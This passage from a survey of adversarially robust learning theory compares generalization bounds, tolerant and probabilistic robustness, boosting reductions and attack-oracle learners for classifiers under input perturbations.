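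### How the bounds compare

In the table, "sum" means the sum of the absolute weights in a matrix, and the spectral norm is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. All the bounds shrink as 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors.

| Bound | Loss and network | Depth | Width h and inputs N | Norms | Radius r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues, surrogate | semidefinite surrogate, one hidden layer | fixed | logarithmic | spectral norms and sums | linear |
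| Khim and Loh | tree-transformed network, any depth | as in the ordinary bounds | as in the ordinary bounds | products of layer norms | one added term |
| Awasthi and colleagues | robust loss, one hidden layer | fixed | √(N·h) | product of the two layers' norms | linear |
| Xiao and colleagues, 2022 | robust loss, any depth | √(l·log l) | h | product of Frobenius norms | linear |
| Xiao and colleagues, 2024 | robust loss, any depth | up to l^(3/2) when layers are alike | logarithmic | product of spectral norms, times ratios of sum to spectral norm | linear, with a factor √N for pixel shifts |
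| Yin and colleagues, lower bound | robust margin, any depth | none | √N for pixel shifts | product of spectral norms | linear |

A rough calculation shows how far the two deep-network bounds on the robust loss are from a useful guarantee. Consider a network with three 3,072 by 3,072 weight matrices, independent Gaussian weights, Euclidean perturbations, and n = 50,000 training examples. The sum of the absolute weights in each matrix is about 68,000 times its spectral norm. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the 2024 bound on the gap is more than 1,000 even at the largest margin the network could reach, and the 2022 bound is more than 300,000. A gap between two error rates can't exceed 1, so both bounds are uninformative here. A bound based on the number of weights doesn't help either, since this network has 566 weights for every training example. Trained matrices differ from random ones,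 but the sum of their absolute weights would have to be far smaller relative to their spectral norm to bring the bounds below 1.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

A PAC-Bayes bound covers a classifier that draws its weights at random from a distribution Q for each prediction. The learner fixes a reference distribution Q₀ before seeing the data and may then choose Q freely. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average robust risk under Q is at most the average robust training error plus

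√((KL + ln(2√n/δ))/(2n)),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far Q has moved from Q₀. With n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, a divergence of 1,000 gives a gap of 0.1, and one of 100,000 gives a gap of about 1. The proof only requires a loss between 0 and 1, so the maximum over U(x) causes no difficulty as long as it stays inside the loss.

The difficulty returns for a guarantee on a single fixed network, because the proof must show that noise in the weights barely changes the score at any perturbed input. A network with large norms tolerates little noise, and with little noise the divergence is large, so the product of layer norms enters the bound again. Neyshabur and colleagues made this argument for ordinary error in 2018. Xiao and colleagues credit Farnia and colleagues (2018) and a 2023 paper of their own with extending it to adversarial error. Yin and colleagues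 point out that Farnia and colleagues assume the learner knows the adversary's attack algorithm, which requires less than robustness to every perturbation in U(x).

Evaluating any of these bounds numerically also requires the robust training error, which an attack can underestimate. A valid certificate therefore requires a method that proves no harmful perturbation exists, such as the semidefinite relaxation.

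In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy optimized Q to obtain PAC-Bayes bounds below 1 on the ordinary error of small networks with random weights. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (Than and Phan, 2025) reports bounds below 1 on the same error for 30 unmodified image classifiers with up to 600 million weights. For one large network with a validation error of 0.2, the bound is 0.3. Than and Phan divide the input space into regions and add to the training error a quantity that depends only on how many training images fall into each region.

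The theorem can't be correct in the generality stated, because it allows the classifier to depend on the training set in any way. A classifier that memorizes the training images and mislabels every other input has zero training error, so the theorem would imply an error of at most 0.3, but its error on new images is 1. So 0.3 is not a safe guarantee, and replacing ordinary loss with robust loss would not fix this.

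### Unfolding networks and quantum classifiers

*Adversarial Generalization of Unfolding (Model-based) Networks* (Kouni, 2025) studies networks that reconstruct an image from a few noisy measurements. Each layer of an unfolding network performs one step of a classical reconstruction algorithm, and all L layers share one learned matrix with T rows. For Euclidean FGSM attacks of size r, the bound on the adversarial generalization gap grows like √(T·L·log(1 + r)/n). Kouni contrasts this with earlier bounds, which grow linearly in r and with the product of the layers' norms.

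The comparison leaves out the number of weights. The full bound also contains the square root of the number of pixels, so it grows with the square root of the number of learned weights. In the experiments on 50,000 greyscale CIFAR-10 images, the learned matrix had 10,240 rows and 1,024 columns, so √(weights/n) was about 14.5 before including the logarithm and constants. The measured gap in mean squared error was at most 0.00012 for attacks of size up to 1. The gap rose with L and r roughly as the bound predicts, but the bound is far too large to predict the gap's size. The bound also gives no guarantee against stronger attacks, although the gap followed the same trend in tests with a ten-step attack.

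The decomposition from the linear case carries over to quantum classifiers, which encode an input in a quantum state and predict from the expected value of a measurement. *On the Generalization of Adversarially Trained Quantum Classifiers* (Georgiou, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) bounds the adversarial complexity by the ordinary complexity plus a term of order 1/√n. When the classifier encodes each of the N input coordinates as a rotation angle, this extra term vanishes as N grows. For linear classifiers with a Euclidean limit on the weights and pixel shifts, it grows with √N.

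### Predicting numbers instead of labels

In robust regression, the learner predicts a number between 0 and 1, and the robust loss on (x, y) is the largest value of |h(z) − y| over z in the perturbation set U(x). In *Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability of Real-Valued Functions* (2024), Attias and Hanneke proved that a class is learnable for every choice of perturbation sets if its fat-shattering dimension is finite at every scale.

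A class of functions shatters m inputs at scale γ if one can choose a level t_i for each input so that, for every pattern of "above" and "below", some function in the class is at least t_i + γ where the pattern requires "above" and at most t_i − γ where it requires "below". The fat-shattering dimension at scale γ, written fat(γ), is the size of the largest set of inputs the class shatters at that scale. For increasing functions from the real line to the interval from 0 to 1, it is 1/(2γ) rounded down. An increasing function can be γ above the level at one input and γ below the level at the next only if the second level is at least 2γ higher, and this limits how many levels fit between 0 and 1. The dimension is 5 at γ = 0.1 and grows without limit as γ approaches 0.

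The boosting method for classification fails here because a real-valued function can have the same moderate error on every example, and reweighting the examples then has no effect. Attias and Hanneke therefore give each training example its own error limit, set by the loss of the best function in the class on that example. They find functions that nearly meet these limits on most examples and combine those functions.

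Averaging predictors avoids the factor of two that a majority vote adds to the bound on the robust loss. At every z, the error of the average is at most the average of the errors, so the robust loss of the average is at most the average of the robust losses. If the class is convex, the average stays in it and the learner is proper. Linear functions with a norm limit form a convex class, but networks of a fixed architecture generally do not. For some nonconvex classes, every proper learner fails, as in classification.

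The averaging learner needs on the order of fat(ε)³·fat*(ε)/ε⁵ examples, up to logarithms, where fat* is the dual dimension, obtained by swapping the roles of inputs and functions. A learner that takes the median of its functions needs only fat(ε)·fat*(ε)/ε², which is 25,000 times smaller for ε = 0.1 and fat(ε) = 5. However, the median of several linear functions is usually not linear. As in the 2019 bound for classification, the dual dimension can be exponential in the original dimension. The bagging proofs of 2026 rely on counting binary labelings, so they do not directly remove the dual dimension from these bounds.

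For linear functions with weights and inputs of Euclidean length at most 1, both dimensions are of order 1/ε², so the number of examples the median learner needs is bounded by order 1/ε⁶. This bound does not depend on N and holds for any perturbation sets inside the unit ball, including irregular ones such as the polygons for which uniform convergence fails. The dual-norm formula applies only when the perturbation set is a norm ball.

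## What becomes easier when the robustness requirement is relaxed?

So far, a learner has had to compete with the best classifier in H on the same perturbation sets, and a single mislabeled perturbation has counted as an error. Tolerant learning relaxes the first requirement by comparing the learner with classifiers that face a stronger adversary, and probabilistic robustness relaxes the second by ignoring a small fraction of the perturbations. Either change can make a single run of RERM useful on classes where it would otherwise fail.

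### Tolerance

Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance*, introduced the tolerant setting for perturbation sets that are balls. The adversary can move x by up to r. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's robust risk at radius r must be at most

(lowest robust risk in H at radius (1 + γ)r) + ε.

The tolerance γ is a positive number unrelated to the margin in the previous section. Ashtiani and colleagues argue that people rarely know exactly how far an input can move before its label changes, so there is little reason to insist on the optimum for one exact radius.

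The guarantee can become useless when the larger radius makes the perturbation balls around examples with opposite labels overlap, as with the transductive learner's benchmark at radius 2r. If a negative input at 1 and a positive input at 3 are equally likely and r = 0.8, the benchmark risk is zero for γ < 0.25 and 1/2 for γ ≥ 0.25.

### Perturb and smooth

The first tolerant learner uses no robust training.

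1. Replace each training input x with a random point from the ball of radius (1 + γ)r around it, and keep the label.
2. Train an ordinary learner on these points.
3. Label a test input z by the majority label that the trained classifier gives in the ball of radius γr around z.

If the adversary moves x to z, the small ball around z lies inside the large ball around x and fills a fraction (γ/(1 + γ))^N of it. Suppose the trained classifier mislabels less than a third of this fraction of the large ball. Then it mislabels less than a third of the small ball around every z the adversary can choose, and the majority is always right. The ordinary learner therefore has to reach a risk of about (ε/3)·(γ/(1 + γ))^N. If some classifier in H has zero robust risk at the larger radius, this takes on the order of

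(1 + 1/γ)^N·(d + log(1/δ))/ε

examples. For γ = 0.1, the first factor is 121 when N = 2 and about 10^3,199 for images with 3,072 pixel values.

Without tolerance, the method fails even for thresholds. Suppose a negative input at −1 and a positive input at 1 are equally likely, and the adversary can move each by any distance below 1. Only a threshold at exactly 0 has zero robust risk. An ordinary learner trained on randomly perturbed points almost surely picks a different threshold, which has a robust risk of 1/2. RERM finds the right threshold from one example of each label.

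Ashtiani and colleagues removed the exponential factor with a second learner. It uses boosting to shrink the volume of errors in the large balls around the training inputs, and then smooths the vote. The error of boosting falls exponentially with the number of rounds, so the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the volume ratio. Up to logarithms, the learner needs

(d·N·log(1 + 1/γ) + log(1/δ))/ε

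examples in the realizable case, and the same expression with ε² in the agnostic case. The 2019 boosting learner had to be right at every perturbed input, which brought in the dual VC dimension d*. Here the vote may be wrong on a tiny volume because smoothing removes those errors. The method is still cumbersome. For n = 50,000, N = 3,072 and γ = 0.1, the proof uses about 133,000 rounds.

*Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification* (2025) constructs a tolerant learner differently. It covers the input space with K balls of radius proportional to γr and considers the labelings H gives their centres. An online algorithm predicts by majority vote over the labelings still possible, so each mistake eliminates at least half of them. The resulting compression scheme keeps on the order of d·log(eK/d) examples.

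### One run of RERM

The RERM-and-Smooth learner in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* runs RERM once, for the larger radius (1 + γ)r, and then applies the same smoothing over balls of radius γr. In the realizable case, its sample complexity is again of order d·N·log(1 + 1/γ)/ε, up to logarithmic factors.

The proof replaces each large ball with a finite set of points, which the learner never has to construct. For any class H of VC dimension d, we can choose a set of order d/η points in the ball such that if some h in H gives the same label to at least a fraction η of the ball, it also gives that label to one of the points. Take η to be a third of the volume ratio between the small and large balls. If the smoothed classifier errs at some z, the RERM output mislabels at least half of the small ball around z, so it mislabels one of the chosen points. The robust risk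 of the smoothed classifier is therefore at most the RERM output's risk on the finite sets, and the bound for k perturbations per example applies to that risk.

For the class with private inputs, smoothing removes the isolated errors, so every smoothed classifier is positive throughout the relevant balls.

A variant also handles the agnostic setting. It covers the input space with a grid, runs RERM on the grid points inside each large ball, and gives a test input the label of its nearest grid point. For pixel shifts and γ = 0.1, each large ball contains about 11^3,072 grid points, a number whose base-2 logarithm is about 10,600. For digital images with shifts of up to 8 levels, the logarithm of the perturbation set's size is already at most about 12,600, so tolerance improves the bound for RERM by only about 15%.

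Both learners are "almost proper" because their output is a slightly altered member of H. Some alteration is unavoidable. For every dimension, the same paper constructs a class of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can learn, even with tolerance and Euclidean balls. The construction is on the real line, with inputs x_j so far apart that even the enlarged balls do not meet. Each set Z of indices gets its own prime number p, and the classifier h_Z labels the points

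x_j + r/p, x_j + r/p², x_j + r/p³, …

positive for every j in Z, and everything else negative. Powers of different primes never coincide, so at most one classifier labels any given point positive, and the VC dimension is 1. The points converge to x_j, so h_Z makes a robust error on the negative example x_j at every radius, however small. Its pattern of errors is the same at radius r and at radius (1 + γ)r, so the earlier proof that proper learners fail still applies.

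### Classes on which tolerance makes RERM enough

*Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance* rules out isolated errors by assuming that the class H is regular, meaning that for some fixed α and every h in H, each input lies in a ball of radius α on which h is constant. Halfspaces are regular, as are classes with sufficiently smooth boundaries. The perturbation sets may have any shape, and the benchmark expands each by an absolute distance t.

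The learner draws a distance s at random between almost 0 and t, expands every perturbation set by s, and runs RERM. Its output belongs to H, and on the order of d·N/ε² examples suffice, up to logarithmic factors. Regularity guarantees that any error outside a thin outer layer of the expanded set is surrounded by enough other errors to include a point of a fine grid. The random choice of s handles errors in that layer. The lowest training error can rise by at most 1 in total as s grows, so a random s is unlikely to fall where the training error rises sharply.

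Without tolerance, proper learning can fail even for a natural class, such as half-planes whose boundary passes within a distance W of the origin. Every such half-plane is positive somewhere on a circle around the origin with radius slightly above W, but some are positive only on a very short arc. The counterexample cuts the circle into one piece for each way of choosing n of 3n negative examples (3,003 pieces for n = 5). Each example's perturbation set is the union of the pieces whose choice includes it. Every half-plane in the class then makes robust errors on at least n of the 3n examples, and for each choice of n examples, some half-plane errs on exactly those n.

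The class of all half-planes avoids this problem because it contains one that is negative on the whole circle. Restricting the distance to the origin removes that half-plane, and the projection number rises from 4 to infinity. Tolerance restores the guarantee for the restricted class, but the guarantee can be trivial. If the pieces are so narrow that every point of the circle lies within t of every perturbation set, every half-plane in the restricted class errs on every example at the benchmark, and the guarantee is only that the risk is at most 1 + ε.

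### Ignoring a small fraction of perturbations

Let p be the probability that a random perturbation of x, for example one drawn uniformly from the ball around x, makes h output the wrong label. Under probabilistic robustness, as defined in *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022), h makes an error on (x, y) only if p exceeds a chosen level ρ.

Probabilistic robustness requires a classifier to be correct on all but a fraction ρ of the perturbations of each input, rather than on every one. For two Gaussian clouds in N dimensions and Euclidean perturbations of fixed size, the best linear classifier under this criterion provably loses almost no accuracy when N is large. The gap between its probabilistic risk and the lowest possible ordinary risk shrinks as 1/√N for every fixed ρ between 0 and 1/2, whereas with a worst-case adversary the gap does not vanish. This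 is because a random perturbation mostly points in directions that don't affect the classifier's output. For N = 3,072, only about 1% of the perturbations in a ball of radius r move an input towards the boundary by more than 0.042r, while an adversary can move it by r.

Robey and colleagues also proposed a training method that samples random perturbations of each image and minimizes the average loss over the worst fraction ρ of them. They tested it on CIFAR-10 with pixel shifts of up to 8/255. The table gives the percentage of test images each network labeled correctly. The last column refers to projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes repeated steps along the gradient of the loss.

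| Training method | Unperturbed | At least 99% of random perturbations | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| standard | 94.38 | 79.17 | 1.25 |
| adversarial (PGD) | 84.38 | 82.32 | 47.07 |
| probabilistic | 93.82 | 88.55 | 0.71 |

The probabilistic method keeps nearly all the ordinary accuracy and beats the others on random perturbations, but it is no better than standard training against the attack. The guarantee from a low probabilistic risk covers random noise and does not protect against an adversary who can search for the remaining 1% of perturbations.

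### Why a jump in the loss matters

Robey and colleagues showed that for some classes, learning takes a constant number of examples if the classifier may err on a fraction ρ > 0 of perturbations, while worst-case robustness can require arbitrarily many. The relaxation does not always help, since Raman and colleagues proved that proper learners can fail under this loss too. They also found a family of relaxed losses for which minimizing training error succeeds on every class of finite VC dimension, with any perturbation sets.

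Losses in this family are functions of p that change gradually. One member is p itself, the average error under random perturbations. Another is min(p/ρ, 1), which becomes stricter as ρ shrinks. If the loss has slope at most L as a function of 1 − 2p, the sufficient number of examples is of order

(d·L²·log(L/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε².

For min(p/ρ, 1), L is 1/(2ρ), so the requirement grows as 1/ρ².

The proof bounds the Rademacher complexity of the losses.

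1. The probability p is an average, over random perturbations, of the ordinary error of h at the perturbed input.
2. The best fit to random signs by an average is at most the average of the best fits. For each fixed choice of perturbations, the best fit is the ordinary complexity of H on n inputs, which d controls.
3. Applying a function with slope at most L multiplies the complexity by at most L.

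The first two steps hold for the loss of Robey and colleagues, but the third does not, because the loss jumps from 0 to 1 at p = ρ. Even the first step fails for the worst-case loss, because it is a maximum rather than an average. In the class on which proper learning fails, tiny regions raise the classifiers' p above ρ. With 30 balls and ρ = 0.1, each region fills less than a billionth of its ball. The jump turns this small difference in p into a full error, whereas a gradual loss would barely change.

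A proper learner can also handle the jump in the loss if it is judged at level ρ but compared with the best classifier's error at a lower, stricter level ρ*. A ramp that rises from 0 at ρ* to 1 at ρ lies between the two losses and has a bounded slope. Raman and colleagues use this ramp only in the proof. The learner minimizes training error at level ρ*, and on the order of d/((ρ − ρ*)²·ε²) examples suffice, up to logarithmic factors.

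The same technique gives a guarantee for RERM on classes where RERM's robust risk can stay high. With order d/(ρ²ε²) examples, up to logarithmic factors, RERM's probabilistic risk at level ρ is within ε of the lowest worst-case robust risk in H.

### What the relaxations still offer after 2026

The case for tolerance rested partly on sample size, because in 2022 the best general bound without it could be exponential in d. Tolerance no longer gives a better rate. Montasser's bagging learner competes at the radius r itself and needs only on the order of d/ε examples, ignoring the term in δ. This is smaller than the best tolerant bound by a factor of about N·log(1 + 1/γ), or 7,400 for N = 3,072 and γ = 0.1.

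The 2026 bounds also weaken the sample-size argument for probabilistic robustness. A classifier's probabilistic risk never exceeds its robust risk, so Hanneke and Shaeiri's optimal agnostic learner comes within ε of the same benchmark as RERM, using on the order of d/ε² examples. For ρ = 0.01, the bound for RERM is 10,000 times larger, ignoring logarithmic factors.

The relaxations still save training runs. The table omits constants, logarithms and the terms in δ.

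| Learner | Benchmark | Examples, realizable | Training runs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| perturb-and-smooth | radius (1 + γ)r | (1 + 1/γ)^N·d/ε | 1, ordinary | smoothed classifier |
| RERM-and-Smooth | radius (1 + γ)r | d·N·log(1 + 1/γ)/ε | 1, robust | smoothed classifier |
| RERM on a regular class | sets expanded by t | d·N/ε² | 1, robust | member of H |
| bagging | radius r | d/ε | d*, robust | majority vote |

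For d = 10, bagging may need about 2,000 runs of RERM, and every prediction evaluates all of the resulting classifiers. RERM-and-Smooth trains and stores only one classifier. It can label an input by sampling points from the small ball instead of computing the exact majority. On examples where the proof guarantees success, less than a third of the ball has the wrong label, so about 125 samples give the right majority with probability 99.9%. For pixel shifts, the grid version takes even less computation, because it finds the nearest grid point by rounding each pixel value.

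Montasser's proof that a learner may need d* runs uses artificial perturbation sets, so it does not show that a learner without tolerance needs that many for ordinary balls. For halfspaces and norm balls, one run of RERM is enough even without tolerance. The computational benefit of tolerance is therefore clearest for classes whose adversarial VC dimension is very large or unknown.

Tolerance only partly simplifies semi-supervised learning. The 2025 learner runs RERM on every possible labeling of the unlabeled inputs and uses the labeled examples to choose among the results. This replaces the special learner for partial classifiers with a familiar routine, and the number of labels needed grows only logarithmically with d. However, with n unlabeled inputs, the learner must run RERM 2^n times.

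Tolerance also helps less when the perturbation sets are irregular. A tolerant learner that can access these sets only through random samples may need on the order of (Δ/t)^N samples, where Δ is the largest diameter of a perturbation set. With Δ = 20t and N = 10, that is about 10^13 samples, so the learner has to be able to run RERM on the expanded sets instead.

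## Can a robust learner be built from an ordinary learner or from an attack?

Most of the robust learners described so far run RERM, which ordinary training software can't do directly. RERM also needs a description of U, which is hard to write down for a set such as "all images that look the same to a person". Some robust learners avoid the first problem by calling an ordinary learner many times, and others avoid the second by querying an attack.

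### Two loops of boosting

Suppose every U(x) contains at most k inputs, and an ordinary learner trains on all perturbed versions of the n training inputs, at most nk in total, each with its original label. If k is 100 or more, a classifier can be right on 99% of these inputs and still make a robust error on every training example.

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro solved this problem for the realizable setting in *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning* (2020). Their reduction treats the ordinary learner as a black box. An inner loop lists every perturbed version of a small set of training examples and runs boosting on the list, using the ordinary learner to produce the classifiers. Like the 2019 learner, it then keeps only on the order of d* of these classifiers, whose majority vote still makes no robust errors on the small set.

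This loop serves the same purpose as RERM, but the classifier from a single run of RERM can have a high robust risk. The outer loop is therefore the 2019 boosting learner with the inner loop in place of RERM. In each round it draws points from the weighted list of all nk perturbed versions, replaces each point with the training example it came from, and runs the inner loop on those examples. Each voter then depends on only a few training examples, so the compression argument applies and the sample size does not depend on k. The sample size is of order d·d*²/ε, up to logarithms, where d and d* are measured on the set of classifiers that the ordinary learner can output.

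Both loops take on the order of log(nk) rounds, so the reduction makes on the order of (log n + log k)² calls, plus a term in δ. Ignoring constants, this is about 260 calls for n = 10,000 and k = 1,000, but about 76 million for shifts of up to 8 levels on 3,072 pixel values with n = 50,000. In the second case, the list of perturbations would also be far too long to store. The reduction doesn't need the list if a routine can sample from U(x) with given weights, because a perturbation's weight depends only on how many earlier classifiers label it correctly.

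Montasser observes that reductions of this kind all build a substitute for RERM, which bagging can then use. Replacing the outer loop here with bagging reduces the sample size to order d·d*/ε, up to logarithmic factors, and the number of calls to order d*·log(nk), up to a factor of log d*. The number of calls then grows with log k instead of (log k)².

No reduction can avoid the growth with log k. Montasser and colleagues proved that, for every large enough k, some perturbation sets of size k force every reduction to make at least

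log k / log(2/ε)

calls for some class, where ε is the error of the ordinary learner. This holds even if the learner's outputs have VC dimension 1 and the reduction has up to k⁹/8 training examples. The formula corresponds to a learner that errs, in every call, on a fraction ε/2 of the perturbations that all earlier classifiers mislabeled. After T calls, k·(ε/2)^T perturbations remain that no classifier gets right, and this number falls below 1 only when T reaches the bound.

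With ε = 0.01, a million perturbations require three calls. The pixel-shift sets would give a bound of about 1,640 calls, but the proof does not cover digital images because it needs at least k^(10k) different inputs.

### When every classifier makes robust errors

The reduction assumes that some classifier in H has zero robust risk. *Agnostic Multi-Robust Learning Using ERM* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which this assumption fails and plain ERM on the perturbed copies does badly, even for thresholds. The example has 100 positive examples at 1 and 100 negative examples at −1, each with 100 perturbations. One negative example has all its perturbations at 0, and 99 of the positive examples have one perturbation each at 0. All other perturbations are at 0.75 for positive examples and −0.75 for negative ones.

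The point 0 now has 100 negative copies and 99 positive ones. ERM minimizes the number of mislabeled copies, so it labels 0 negative, which causes robust errors on 99 of the 200 examples. Labeling 0 positive would cause only one robust error, because the robust risk counts an example once however many of its copies are mislabeled.

Ahmadi and colleagues fix this with an algorithm that Feige, Mansour and Schapire published in 2015. After each call to ERM, the algorithm raises the weights of the mislabeled perturbations, then rescales the weights within each example so that every example keeps the same total weight. In the example above, the 99 positive copies at 0 gain weight until together they outweigh the single negative example. ERM then labels 0 positive in every later round, and so does the majority vote over all rounds.

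Given on the order of d·(log k)²/ε⁴ examples, up to logarithmic factors, the robust risk after 32·ln(k)/ε² rounds is at most twice the best robust risk in H, plus ε. For k = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, this takes about 22,000 calls to ERM. The factor of two again comes from taking a majority vote when no classifier in H has zero robust risk. The 2026 agnostic learners avoid this factor, but they need exact RERM on data where every classifier makes robust errors, and this algorithm does not provide exact RERM on such data.

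The method suits attacks that reduce to a moderate number of perturbations. An adversary who pastes a patch onto an image can choose among exponentially many designs. A defender can use masks, which are blocks that blank out part of the image. Xiang and colleagues showed in 2022 that a classifier that is right under every pair of masks can be turned into one that withstands every patch design. The learner then only has to handle the masked images, whose number is polynomial in the image size.

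Ahmadi and colleagues also add a layer of boosting over groups of inputs, which keeps robust errors from concentrating in one group, such as neighbouring frames of a driving video. The classifier does not need a test input's group label.

### Learners that are robust on only a few inputs

Trained networks are often accurate on unperturbed inputs but withstand attacks on only some of them. In early 2022, the best robust accuracy under shifts in pixel values was about 66% on CIFAR-10 and 38% on the larger ImageNet collection, according to figures quoted in *Boosting Barely Robust Learners* (Blum, Montasser and colleagues, 2022). They asked whether boosting can start from a learner that is robust on only a fraction β of inputs, where β is far below one half.

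A barely robust learner must work for every distribution on which the target classifier has zero robust risk. Its output must have a small ordinary error and, for at least a fraction β of inputs x, must give the same label to x and to every input that shares a perturbation with x. If the perturbations of each input form a ball of radius r, these inputs form the ball of radius 2r around x.

The algorithm builds a cascade of classifiers.

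1. Train a first classifier h on the original distribution.
2. Turn h into a classifier that can abstain. Given z, it checks every input that the adversary could have moved to z. If h gives them all the same label, it outputs that label, and otherwise it abstains.
3. Collect new examples for which every classifier so far abstains on at least one perturbation. Train the next classifier on these examples, and repeat.
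4. Label a test input z with the first classifier in the cascade that does not abstain.

The inputs that a classifier checks in the second step include the unperturbed input x. If the classifier labels z at all, it therefore gives z the label h(x), so an error on z is also an ordinary error on x. If h is constant within distance 2r of x, the classifier never abstains on a perturbation of x. Each round therefore multiplies the uncovered share of inputs by at most 1 − β, and after ln(2/ε)/β rounds that share is at most ε/2. Ordinary errors add at most another ε/2 if each classifier has an ordinary error of at most βε/2.

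For β = 10% and ε = 0.1, this takes 30 rounds, each with an ordinary error of at most 0.5%. The algorithm needs up to 1,200 times as many examples as one run of the barely robust learner, because it discards the examples that earlier classifiers cover.

If β exceeds one half, ordinary boosting succeeds with robustness at radius r instead of the doubled radius. Blum and colleagues proved that robustness at radius r is not enough for β = 1/2. The touching intervals, where the adversary can move inputs with opposite labels to a shared point, show why. A learner can label all the touching points with whichever label is more common in its sample, and the resulting classifier is robust on about half the inputs and makes no ordinary errors. But the learner still has to guess in copies it has not seen, so with many more copies than examples its average robust risk is close to one half at best. Blum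 and colleagues also proved a converse, that any learner that reaches robust risk ε yields a barely robust one at the doubled radius with β = (1 − ε)/2.

The requirement on distributions is hard to meet in practice because, from the second round on, the learner has to be robust on a fraction β of the inputs on which its earlier classifiers failed. A network that is robust on 66% of images may be robust on none of the rest. Labeling a test input also requires a proof that the network's prediction is constant on a ball around it.

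### Querying an attack

*Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) drops the assumption that the learner knows U. Instead, the learner can query a perfect attack oracle with a classifier and a labelled example (x, y). The oracle returns some z in U(x) that the classifier mislabels, or confirms that none exists.

Adversarial training suggests a loop that attacks the classifier, adds the adversarial example it finds to the training data, and trains again. With ordinary ERM, this loop can take k queries on an example with k perturbations. Suppose the example is (x, +1), and H contains the all-positive classifier and, for each perturbation, one classifier that is negative only there. Each time ERM trains on the perturbations found so far, it may return a classifier that errs on one not yet found. Montasser and colleagues proved in 2020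 that any reduction with access only to an ERM and a perfect attack oracle needs at least k queries in some cases, even when the VC dimension is 1.

An online learner avoids this problem. It receives inputs one at a time, predicting each label before seeing the correct one. In the example, a learner that predicts positive until it sees a negative label makes at most one mistake on any sequence labeled by a member of H.

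The Littlestone dimension L of a class H measures how many mistakes an online learner has to make in the worst case. It is the depth of the deepest complete binary tree, with an input at every node and branches for the labels +1 and −1, such that for every path from the root, H contains a classifier that gives the labels along the path. An opponent can force L mistakes by walking down the tree and always declaring the learner's prediction wrong. Littlestone proved in 1987 that a suitable learner never makes more than L mistakes.

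Thresholds have VC dimension 1 but can have a large Littlestone dimension L. With 1,024 thresholds, an opponent can force 10 mistakes by repeatedly choosing the middle input, calling the learner's answer wrong, and keeping the half of the remaining thresholds consistent with that correction. For all thresholds on the real line, the opponent can continue forever, so L is infinite. A finite class H has L at most log₂|H|, so L is at most 32 million for a network with a million 32-bit weights.

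### From mistakes to a robust learner

Montasser and colleagues' simplest learner cycles through the training set. For each example, it queries the oracle about the current classifier and passes any returned z, with its label y, to the online learner. It stops after a full pass without errors.

In the realizable setting, some member of H labels every returned z correctly, so the online learner makes at most L mistakes and the process ends within L + 1 passes. The final classifier depends only on the examples on which the learner made mistakes. By a compression argument, on the order of (L + log(1/δ))/ε examples therefore suffice, with about L times as many queries.

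### Why more data cannot replace queries

The thresholds also give a lower bound. Let P put half its weight on the lowest of 1,025 points, labeled −1, and half on the highest, labeled +1. Let c be a secret cut among the 1,024 that separate these two points. The adversary can move the lowest point to any point below c and the highest point to any point at or above c. Only the classifier with cut c has zero robust risk on P, and every other classifier has robust risk at least 1/2.

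A learner that knows the perturbation set U can determine the cut c directly. Without U, more data doesn't help, because the training examples only repeat the same two points. If the learner submits a cut t below c along with the lowest point, the oracle can return the mislabeled point nearest to that example, which is t itself. The learner then finds out only that c is greater than t. Montasser and colleagues proved that such an oracle forces the learner to make at least half of log₂ 1,024 queries, or 5, while binary search needs 10. On the real line, the number of queries required has no upper limit.

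The lower bound extends to every class, because a class with Littlestone dimension L contains on the order of log L thresholds over some set of inputs. Learning the class therefore takes at least on the order of log log L queries. This is far below the upper bounds, but it still implies that a class is robustly learnable with a perfect attack oracle and arbitrary unknown perturbation sets only if L is finite. The simple learner shows that a finite L is also sufficient.

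### Fewer examples or fewer queries

For many classes, L is much larger than d. Montasser and colleagues gave a second learner whose sample size does not depend on L. It uses the 2019 boosting method, with the repeated passes in place of RERM. The learner must run these passes on every subset of a certain size and then find every kind of perturbation that the resulting classifiers can distinguish. The number of queries is L times a factor exponential in d²·d*².

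Bagging needs only on the order of d* runs of RERM and avoids the search for distinguishable perturbations. Montasser bounds the number of queries by L times a polynomial in d and d*. When the online learner always outputs members of H, each run on n examples takes at most n(L + 1) queries, so d* runs with n of order d/ε take on the order of d·d*·L/ε queries.

The table omits constants, logarithms and the terms in δ.

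| Learner | Robust risk | Examples | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| repeated passes | ε, realizable | L/ε | L²/ε |
| boosting (2021) | ε, realizable | d·d*²/ε | exponential in d²·d*², times L |
| bagging, online learner within H | ε, realizable | d/ε | d·d*·L/ε |
| weighted majority | twice the best in H, plus ε | L/ε² | L²/ε⁴ |
| boosting, agnostic (2021) | best in H, plus ε | d·d*²/ε² | exponential in the number of examples |

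Bagging does not remove the exponential complexity in the last row, because the agnostic learner must first find the largest subset of the training set that some hypothesis in H labels robustly. With only an attack oracle, the known way to find it is to try every subset.

### Attackers that sometimes fail

Montasser and colleagues also considered a system that is attacked while in use. If the operator finds out about each successful attack and passes z and its true label to the online learner, any attacker succeeds at most L times in total. This holds even if the attacker knows the current classifier and changes strategy, provided that some classifier in H withstands every perturbation in U. In the threshold construction, any learner again suffers a number of successful attacks proportional to L, even if it knows P.

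If the learner must be finished before release, it can train against an imperfect attack algorithm. It updates the online learner after each successful attack and stops when a classifier has survived

(1/ε)·ln(L/δ)

attacks in a row. For L = 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this means 53 attacks in a row and fewer than 600 in total. A classifier that the attack defeats with probability above ε survives that long with probability at most δ/L. The guarantee covers only future attacks by the same algorithm, which must not adapt over time.

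### A family of possible perturbation sets

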